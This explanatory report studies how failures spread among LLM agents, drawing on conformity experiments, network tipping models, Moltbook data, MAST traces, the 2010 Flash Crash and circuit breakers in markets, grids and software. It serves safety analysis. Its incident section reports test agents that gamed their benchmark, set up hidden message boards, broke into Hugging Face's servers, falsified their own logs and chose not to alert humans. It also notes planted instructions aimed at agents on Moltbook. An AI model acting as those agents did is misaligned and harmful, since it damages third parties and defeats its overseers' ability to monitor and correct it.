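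The comparison with people is only a rough benchmark, as the paper notes. People heard recordings by unknown bands, while agents read the lyrics of newly generated songs. People downloaded songs and could sample as many as they liked, but agents recommended songs and had to sample exactly four. Letting agents sample twelve reduced the herding, although the main patterns remained. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw them in a list. Only a human experiment with the agents' materials and rules could show how much of the gap comes from the agents.

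The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all had the same task. More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and a standard index of capability was −0.85. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Today's models are more capable than any of the 13, so they may herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, incentives and persuasion by other agents could increase herding.

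### Groups that stay tipped

A group can also stay with a choice that its members would not have made on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly all cases, the chance of choosing the first opinion fitted the formula

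P = ½ · (1 + tanh[c · (x + h)])

Here x is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first, h is the agent's own bias, and c is how strongly the agent conforms. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

Suppose c is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. But if 95% of the group supports the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The group therefore stays at about 94% support for the second opinion, even though most agents would reject it in an evenly divided group. This can happen only if c is above 1 and the bias, h, is small enough. When c is 2, h must be below about 0.27. With a stronger bias, the group always returns to the first opinion.

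More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within these limits for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one example, groups of 50 Gemma agents always settled on the same opinion when they started evenly split. When 70% started with the other opinion, some runs ended near full agreement on one side and some on the other. When 90% started with it, nearly all runs stayed with that majority.

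De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. The group tipped and did not revert after the stubborn agents left. On a question where the agents' own bias was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. If agents treat factual errors the same way, correcting the agent that started a cascade would not be enough to end it.

De Marzo and colleagues also report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which seems to contradict Hashemi and colleagues. But De Marzo and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' reasoning and gave agents only two labels and the opinions of others. In the song experiment, the more capable models mostly used reasoning and had lyrics to assess. More capable agents may therefore be better at resisting a crowd when they have their own evidence and a chance to reason about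 it, and better at detecting the majority opinion when they have neither.

### Group size and network layout

Small trials can be a misleading guide to how a larger group will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents try to choose the same word from two options. Agents gained points for a match, lost points for a mismatch, and remembered their last five encounters. The whole group nearly always came to agree on one word, even though nothing rewarded group-wide agreement.

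To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for all 1,365 possible memories, then drew from these probabilities instead of calling the model. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, agents preferred one word when asked alone, but groups of six or more settled on the other.

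Flint and colleagues mention a "heavy right tail" in how long groups of intermediate size took to agree, not in how many agents agreed. In the end, the whole group almost always agreed.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000. They let the agents agree on one word, then added a minority committed to the other and measured how large it had to be to convert the rest. These are the median results for 10,000 agents:

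| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with nearly equal numbers of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

On the network with large hubs, 260 well-placed agents could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random. Results varied widely around the medians. In 27 conditions, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed, while in 15 others the agreement collapsed without any committed agents.

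Networks were usually easier to tip than fully mixed groups, in which any agent could meet any other. For Microsoft's Phi-4, replacing the favoured word took 29% of agents in a fully mixed group and 13% in a network where everyone had four contacts. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 24% in the fully mixed group and 31% in the network. A test in a fully mixed group could therefore overstate or understate the danger of tipping in a network.

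Baumann and Starnini point out that this method assumes an agent responds the same way whatever its position in the network, but their own agents' responses varied with position. The assumption is more plausible in the word game, where an agent meets one partner at a time and sees only its own recent encounters, than in a feed that shows what all its contacts have done.

### What tipping does to the distribution of sizes

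Tipping tends to produce a distribution of cascade sizes with two peaks rather than a power law. A disturbance below the tipping point reaches few agents beyond those that started it, while one above it reaches most of the group. De Marzo and colleagues observed both peaks in their groups of 50. Baumann and Starnini report the average reach of each set of runs, which can hide two peaks. Close to a tipping point, an average of 50% could mean that half the runs reached 5% of agents and the other half reached 95%. They do note that single runs at these points either spread widely or did not.

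An operator can then infer little about large cascades from the frequency of small ones. A curve fitted to the first peak would predict almost no cascades as large as those in the second.

A power law remains possible in sparse networks where m is close to 1. The gun post on the sparse network comes closest in these experiments, with m at 0.79. At that value, the branching formula gives a cutoff of roughly 40 agents for cascades from a single sharer, which is too low for a power law over two orders of magnitude.

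How often a large group tips depends heavily on whether its agents fail independently. Suppose a group tips when 16% of its agents make the same error, and each agent has a 1% chance of making it. A group of ten tips when at least two agents make the error, which happens about 0.4% of the time. In a group of 10,000, about 100 agents make the error, and the chance of reaching the 1,600 needed to tip the group is practically zero. A tipping point at a fixed fraction therefore protects large groups from independent errors at random positions.

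Shared errors can still tip a group. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with a hidden correlation of 0.2, at least 200 fail together on 2.3% of inputs, but at least 500 on only 1 in 8,500. If the group tips once 200 agents are wrong, and these agents hold on to their answer as stubbornly as the committed agents did, the rest follow. At least half the group would then fail on 1 input in 43, about 200 times as often as without tipping, even though common-cause failures and contagion would each have looked manageable alone.

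Cascade sizes pooled from many groups could still follow a power law if group sizes do. When every tip takes over a whole group and all groups tip equally often, cascade sizes have the same exponent as group sizes. If groups tip at a rate proportional to their size, the exponent is lower by one. Group sizes with an exponent of 2.5 would then produce cascades with an exponent of 1.5, the same as critical branching. An analyst can tell the two mechanisms apart by dividing each cascade's size by the size of its group. Under tipping, large cascades would all be close to 100% of their group, whereas critical branching would also produce the full range of smaller fractions.

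## Incidents and traces from deployed agents

In an experiment, the researcher plants the error and decides which agents can see it. Nobody has that control over deployed agents, and their logs are usually incomplete. The most detailed record so far is of a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

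Two accounts of the break-in appeared in August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. They examined the agents' logs on OpenAI's premises.

### How isolated agents found each other

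OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a software repository they all used.

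According to OpenAI, agents in training runs had already begun leaving notes in the repository in May, and heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy without the old messages and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about this first message board set up another, which became the main one.

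The boards seem to stem partly from a common cause. Two agents with similar models and similar problems had the same idea within hours of each other, and neither copied the other. OpenAI also says that agents were already using such a board when it trained the research model behind most of the activity.

### How the attack spread

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

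| Time (UTC) | Event | Agents involved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | First message on the main board | 1 |
| Three hours later | Agents ask for help and share ideas | 53 had posted |
| Six hours after the first message | The same | 76 had posted |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them | Not reported |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers | About 20% of those on the board were in the attack |
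| Later on 11 July | Agents run their own commands on the servers | Over 90% of those on the board |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | Not reported |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest | About 700 had taken part |

The attack itself shows strong evidence of contagion. One agent needed most of a day to get from the credentials to a working method. After another agent reproduced and posted the method, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. They are very unlikely to have all found it independently.

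The board's growth doesn't follow a simple epidemic curve. The number of agents posting doubled about every half hour in the first three hours, then slowed over the next three to a pace at which doubling would have taken almost six hours. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. A branching ratio is also hard to define, because a single post could reach every agent that read the board. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

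Very few exposed agents are known to have refused. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. At most about 53 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that decided not to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines but continued with the rest. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

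Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that agents which rarely start an unsafe course of action often continue one they inherit.

### Why some ideas spread and others did not

Agents adopted other ideas from the board much less often. Only about 7% used a method for falsifying parts of their own activity logs. At least three agents seem to have developed such a method before the version that spread appeared. One of them stopped running seconds after its first success, and the other two do not seem to have posted code that others could easily reuse.

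A false belief also drove much of the activity. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They did not submit these answers because they believed a grader would read their logs and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. The belief came from the agents' reading of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the board's founder passed it on to its successor.

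Other errors died out quickly. Some agents thought that memory shortages caused the occasional resets of their working environment, but this theory lost support when others reported resets without any shortage. Agents could not easily check the belief about the grader, because the grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working. In the epidemic model of Xie and colleagues, this difference would mean a higher recovery rate for claims that agents can check than for claims they cannot.

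### What the investigators could not see

The investigators had logs only from agents that had used the board, which was their main limitation in measuring contagion. They could not tell how many agents came close to finding the board, or how many would have attacked Hugging Face without it. The 1,200 agents were a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but nobody knows how many of the others had a chance to join.

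The logs covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. The logs had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them, usually to within a minute, though a few estimates were off by hours. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and there was so much data that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

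It is also unclear how large the cascade would have become without interruption. It had reached 700 when many agents stopped at once on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The end date is debatable too. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the repository. This would be a second cascade if a cascade requires continuous activity, but part of the first if a causal link is enough.

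The choice of unit matters as much. The incident's size was 1,200 if we count agents on the board, 700 if we count attackers, and 41 if we count the Hugging Face data-processing workers on which agents ran commands. Whichever unit we use, this is a single event, so, like the Iberian blackout, it cannot show that the distribution of sizes has a heavy tail.

### Activity on Moltbook

Moltbook provides millions of events, but few are failures. It is a forum, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents up to 6 October for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

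The number of comments per post has a tail exponent of 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments. Over the whole period, however, a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff fits better than a pure power law. Only the launch phase is consistent with a pure power law, with an exponent of about 2.0, so data from only the first few weeks would have led to a different conclusion.

Spam has a large effect on this tail. De Marzo and colleagues removed 0.8% of posts because a few accounts had flooded them with repetitive comments. These posts held about half of all stored comments. Without the filter, many of the largest "cascades" would have been mostly a few programs repeating themselves.

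The shape of the discussions is also evidence against critical branching. In a branching process at its critical point, a discussion with four times as many comments should be about twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, such a discussion was about 1.15 times as deep and 4.6 times as wide, because most agents replied directly to the original post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found that deep chains of replies were rare. A false claim in a popular post could therefore reach many agents, but most would get it directly from the post rather than through other agents.

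### Shared phrases as cascades

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) tried to measure contagion on Moltbook more directly. They searched three weeks of posts for phrases of two to five words used by more than one agent, and treated each phrase as a cascade that began with the earliest post containing it. This gave 10,323 cascades, with a power-law exponent of 2.57 above a lower limit of 104.

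A power law fitted these sizes far better than an exponential. The log-likelihood ratio against a lognormal was only 0.22, so the data were 1.25 times as probable under the power law. Yee and Koh report a p-value of 0.03 for this comparison and call the power law marginally favoured, but in practice the two curves fit equally well. The comparison with a truncated power law was inconclusive too.

A more basic problem with the definition is that two agents can use the same phrase without either having read the other. Some phrases are also much more common than others, and word frequencies can follow a power law by themselves, as they do in *Moby Dick*. The heavy tail in cascade sizes could therefore come from ordinary language use.

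Small cascades also seem to be missing from the data. The reported standard error of 0.016 implies that at least 9,000 of the 10,323 cascades lie above the lower limit of 104. There are exactly 10,000 textual cascades, which suggests that the analysis kept only the most widespread phrases. If so, the data can't be used to tell whether most cascades on Moltbook stay small.

Two further results on how repeated exposure affects adoption are hard to reconcile. In one model, the chance of adopting a phrase rises with each exposure up to about 22, while in the other, each further exposure cuts the rate of adoption by 47%. Neither result should be treated as a measurement of how agents pass on errors.

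### Agents and the people behind them

It is often unclear whether activity on Moltbook came from an agent or from its owner. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If one owner gives 88 agents the same instructions, they may all post the same thing without influencing one another.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. A ratio below 0.5 suggests that the agent posts on its own schedule, and a ratio above 1 suggests human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3%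 looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

Owners had to log their agents in again after a shutdown of the platform, which provided a test of whether irregular timing indicates human prompting. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Timing is still imperfect evidence of it, because an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting would also post irregularly. The promotional language that Li expected from human-prompted agents was also no more common among the irregular ones.

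Li traced six themes that had spread widely, including an invented religion and claims of consciousness. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The features of an original post faded quickly in the replies. Li estimates that about 30% remained after one reply in threads probably started by a human, and about 38% in threads probably started by an agent.

The clearest failure on Moltbook had a common cause, a security breach that forced the whole platform offline for about 44 hours and cut off every agent at once. Malicious posts could also spread failures from agent to agent. An early study cited by Li found attempts to plant instructions for other agents in 2.6% of the content. No study appears to have counted how many agents obeyed such instructions, and that count would be needed to estimate the distribution of cascade sizes.

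### The MAST traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and released more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven agent frameworks. The taxonomy contains 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human experts developed it on a smaller set of traces, and a language model then applied it to the rest.

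In these traces, agents often fail in how they work together. For example, an agent may withhold information that another needs, ignore another agent's input, or finish before anyone has checked the work. The labels record which types of failure occur in a trace, but not whether one led to another, such as whether ignored input led to a missing check.

They give no cascade sizes for the same reason. Of two traces with the same labels, one could contain a single wrong message and the other twenty. Adding up the labels in a trace would count the kinds of failure, not how far they spread. Most of the systems also have only a handful of agents, so even a complete reconstruction could not show a power law in the number of agents affected. Researchers could mark where each error first appears in these traces and which later messages rely on it. They could then count the steps in each chain, at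 least in the longer traces.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets have much better records of how automated programs affect each other. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within minutes.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It describes the crash as follows:

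1. A fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began to sell them, largely to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.
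3. This trading increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices fell further, and many buyers withdrew.
4. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall there. Meanwhile, buyers had also withdrawn from many individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny.

The feedback comes from using volume as a measure of demand. If volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a program with a 9% target raises its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if the extra volume is just the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. An LLM agent could make a similar mistake if it treats each repetition of a claim by others as further evidence for it.

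CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed how much the fund's program mattered. It said that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling, and that more than half of them went through as prices recovered. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash.

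Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, testing each trader's program alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how the programs combined with a large seller and a shortage of buyers.

The dispute about the trigger lasted for years even though investigators had detailed records of individual trades. Such records don't show what would have happened without a particular order. Investigators of LLM agents can sometimes test this by rerunning the agents with one message removed, but they would need many reruns, since the same agent can act differently each time.

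### Coincidence, common cause or cascade

Failures that occur close together in time can look like a cascade even if nothing connects them. If a cloud service, a bank, a phone maker, a government agency and an airline all had serious outages in the same week, the timing alone would not show whether the outages were connected.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. If outages of this importance happened independently, at an average of one a week, five or more would fall in the same calendar week about once every five years. At an average of 1.5 a week, this would happen about once a year. Such clusters are even more common if we count any seven consecutive days, as people do when they notice a cluster only after it has happened.

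A common cause could make clusters more frequent without any outage triggering another. For instance, many organisations might hurry to patch a security flaw in widely used software, and some of the patches could cause outages. If hurried patches raised the average from 1 to 1.5 outages a week, weeks with five or more would become about five times as common. To test this explanation, investigators could check whether each outage followed a patch, and whether similar organisations that had not yet installed the patches had fewer outages.

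Treating the five outages as a cascade would require evidence of a dependency, such as a bank's login system running on a cloud service that had failed shortly before. In that case, the bank's outage should begin after the cloud outage, and a bank that used another provider should be unaffected. Without such evidence, there is no good reason to count the five outages as one event of size five.

### The missing record of incidents

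Utilities' blackout reports give researchers the number of customers affected, but no public record appears to list agent incidents by size. Collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports and have no standard field for how many agents an incident reached.

Published incidents are also unlikely to be representative. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A similar incident that stayed within one company might never have become public. If larger incidents are more likely to be published, the tail can look heavier than it is. For example, if the chance of publication grows with the square root of an incident's size, a true exponent of 2.5 will appear as 2.0 in the published data.

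A useful record would include small incidents and near misses as well as large ones. For each incident, it would list the number of agents affected, the number that could have been affected, the money lost, the start and end times, and the first known cause. It would also show which agents used which other agents' output, because without that information a common-cause failure would look the same as a cascade.

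We can estimate how many incidents such a record would need to tell a power law from a lognormal. Suppose the true distribution is lognormal, and the best-fitting power law above the lower limit has α = 2.5. Let D be the average amount by which one incident above the limit raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the lognormal. For the data to be 20 times as probable under the lognormal as under the power law, the total has to reach ln 20, or about 3. The number of incidents needed is therefore

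n ≈ 3/D

D depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of size. A larger σ makes the lognormal straighter on a log-log plot and harder to distinguish from a power law. For σ = 2, D is about 0.0038, so n is about 800.

| σ of the lognormal | Incidents needed above the lower limit | Chance that such an incident exceeds 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 320 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 in 6,200 |
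| 3 | 3,200 | 1 in 2,300 |

Under the power law, the chance in the last column would be 1 in 1,000. With σ = 2, the two curves differ about sixfold at 100 times the lower limit and about a hundredfold at 1,000 times, so the choice between them matters most for the incidents least likely to be in the record.

These numbers are minimums because they assume that analysts know the lower limit, that all incidents come from the same distribution, and that every size is accurate. If only one incident in ten exceeds the lower limit, getting 800 usable incidents would require collecting 8,000. If the true distribution is a power law, no number of incidents can exclude every lognormal, because a lognormal with a large enough σ looks almost the same.

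At 50 usable incidents a year, collecting 800 would take 16 years. The agents and the links between them would change many times over that period, and pooling incidents from different systems can produce a power law even if none of the systems has one.

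## What circuit breakers have done in markets, grids and software

During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices. The pause was a circuit breaker, a mechanism that cuts or slows interaction when a measured signal passes a set limit. Exchanges, grid operators and software companies have used circuit breakers for decades. Some have contained failures, while others have helped spread them.

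The designer of a breaker has to make five choices: which signal to measure, where to set the limit, what to cut, how long to wait before cutting, and when to reconnect. These are typical choices for four kinds of breaker:

| Breaker | Signal | Limit | What it cuts | Delay | Reconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the last close | 7%, 13% or 20% | All trading in US shares | About a second | After 15 minutes, or the next day at 20% |
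| Relay on a power line | Current or voltage | What the line can safely bear | That line | A fraction of a second to minutes | Automatic retry, or an operator |
| Emergency load shedding in a grid | Frequency of the alternating current | For example 49 Hz, where 50 is normal | Blocks of customers | A fraction of a second | Operators, once supply is sufficient |
| Call-blocking breaker in software | Share of calls to a service that fail | For example half of the last 20 | Calls to that service | Until enough calls have failed | A few trial calls after a pause |

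### Market-wide halts and limits on single shares

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Under the rule in force since 2012, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to give buyers time to enter the market before sellers run out of people to trade with.

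Exchanges added limits on single shares after the Flash Crash, when the market fell by about 9%, too little to trigger the market-wide halt then in force, while some shares traded for a penny. Under the present system, Limit Up/Limit Down, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the past five minutes. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, a share that falls slowly all day may never trigger a pause. The market-wide halt measures the fall from the previous day's close, so slow declines can trigger it too.

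The market-wide halt had its main test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered it four times. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and trading firms, gives these figures for the S&P 500:

| Day | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
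| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt but never reached the 13% limit. All shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price swings soon returned to normal levels for that turbulent spring. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But it could not observe the same days without halts, and three of the four halts came just after the opening, when prices might have settled anyway.

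*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite the initial rise in volatility.

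The halts also showed how hard it is to stop trading in all linked markets at once. CME, which runs the main market for index futures, was not connected to the automatic halt messages, so its staff manually stopped trading about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the gap. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

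The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first limit to the second in seven minutes, as Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported. On 7 January the trading day lasted 14 minutes, not counting the halt, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one.

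The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. Its limits were fixed numbers of points in the Dow Jones index, so they shrank as percentages when share prices rose. By October, they stood at only about 4.5% and 7%, and the market hit both in one afternoon. US regulators concluded that the limits were too low. Observers also suspected that setting them so close together had encouraged selling, because traders knew the higher limit would close the market for the day.

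| Event | Limits | Effect of the higher limit | Time from reopening to the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% and 7% | Closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | Closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | Closed for the day | 1 to 3 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% and 13% | 15-minute halt | Never reached it |

### The magnet effect

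Many observers blamed China's experience on the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to act before a halt and so push the price towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect by comparing a market with a breaker to an otherwise identical one without. Investors in the model can't hold shares with borrowed money through a halt, so those who have borrowed must sell before it begins. As the price nears the limit, they increasingly expect a halt and sell more. Volatility and trading volume rise sharply, and the halt becomes more likely. The breaker also lowers share prices on ordinary days, because investors allow for a possible halt.

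China's quick succession of halts is weaker evidence for this model than it seems, because the limits were so close together. If an index moves at random, the chance that it falls by d percentage points at some time during a period is

2 · (1 − Φ(d/s))

where s is the standard deviation of its movement over the period and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose s is 3 points over the three and a half hours left in a trading day. The chance of falling another 2 points, from China's lower limit to its higher one, is then 50%. The chance of falling 6 points, as between the US limits, is under 5%. China's market would therefore often have closed early without any magnet effect.

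The speed of the fall is harder to explain this way. In the same example, the index would fall 2 points within seven minutes only about once in 4,000 times. But sellers had been able to queue orders during the 15-minute halt, so a rapid fall on reopening doesn't prove that they were trying to sell before the next halt.

Other evidence from China is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares close to their own upper price limits. By one measure, the pull of these limits was six times as strong when the market index came within three percentage points of a market-wide halt, but the data came from only a small group of shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. Not all studies of intraday data from the days of the halts find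 a magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds.

The evidence from March 2020 mostly points the other way. WFE, the stock exchanges' global trade association, found that US traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed nine halts in six countries and found lower trading volume and a steadier market shortly before most of them. The S&P 500 also fell by at most 6.07% on 11 March, less than one percentage point short of the limit.

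Three of the four US halts in 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because the index reached the limit within six minutes of opening. The index approached the limit gradually only on 18 March. The working group also had no data on how traders behave near the 20% limit, the only one that closes the US market for the day. The magnet effect may therefore be strong when a long halt is near, as in China, and weak when the halt is short, as in most of the 2020 cases.

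Triggering halts on a different signal could also reduce the effect. Traders can see exactly how far an index is from a price limit. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a halt triggered by high volatility, regardless of price, distorts trading less than one triggered by a price limit.

### Relays, load shedding and islands

Each relay in a power grid protects a single component by disconnecting it before it overheats or breaks. The power then shifts to other components, so a relay that works correctly can still spread a failure.

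Load shedding disconnects customers instead of equipment. Suppose a town uses 240 MW, supplied equally by three lines that can each carry 100 MW. If one line fails, the other two would have to carry 120 MW each, their relays would trip, and the town would lose all its power. If the operator cuts 40 MW of demand before the relays trip, the two lines carry 100 MW each and stay in service. Finishing before the relays trip matters more than absolute speed, so load shedding that takes ten seconds works if the relays trip after a minute, but not if they trip after five seconds.

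Load shedding also has to suit the problem. It normally responds to falling frequency, a sign that generators can't keep up with demand. It could not stop the 2025 Iberian collapse, where the main problem was high voltage. Cutting demand can raise the voltage further, because it lightens the load on the lines.

Relays can also be faulty. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes "hidden failures", which stay unnoticed until a neighbouring line trips. A relay with a wrong setting may cause no trouble for years, then disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it. Operators can't find such faults by watching the grid in normal conditions, so they have to test the relays under emergency conditions.

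Islanding splits a grid into parts that each balance their own supply and demand. Suppose one region generates 900 MW and uses 1,000, while its neighbour generates 1,100 MW and uses 1,000. Splitting them immediately cuts off 100 MW of demand in the first region. If they stay connected, a cascade might black out both. Measured by lost demand alone, the split is worthwhile if the chance of such a cascade is above 5%, since 5% of 2,000 MW is 100 MW. Operators with only seconds to decide can rarely estimate this chance well. To reconnect the islands, they must first match the islands' frequencies, voltages and phases, or reconnecting can trip the relays again.

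### Breakers in software

Large online services consist of many programs that call each other over a network. If one stops responding, its callers may get stuck waiting, and then their callers may get stuck too.

Suppose a travel website has 100 workers, parts of the program that each handle one request at a time. Every second, five requests need a hotel service that has stopped answering, and each worker waits 30 seconds before giving up. Within about 20 seconds, all 100 workers are waiting for the hotel service, and the site can't sell flights either. Engineers use several mechanisms to prevent this.

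With separate resource pools, the hotel service can tie up at most, say, ten workers, while the other 90 continue to sell flights. This mechanism needs no signal because the limit is always in place. The drawback is that a busy pool can't borrow idle workers from another.

A call-blocking breaker tracks how many calls to a service fail. After too many failures, it rejects further calls immediately, so that no worker has to wait. After a pause, it lets a few trial calls through and restores normal traffic if they succeed. In the example, this breaker would act too late, because the first call would fail only after 30 seconds, when all the workers were already stuck. It would help only if the workers stopped waiting sooner.

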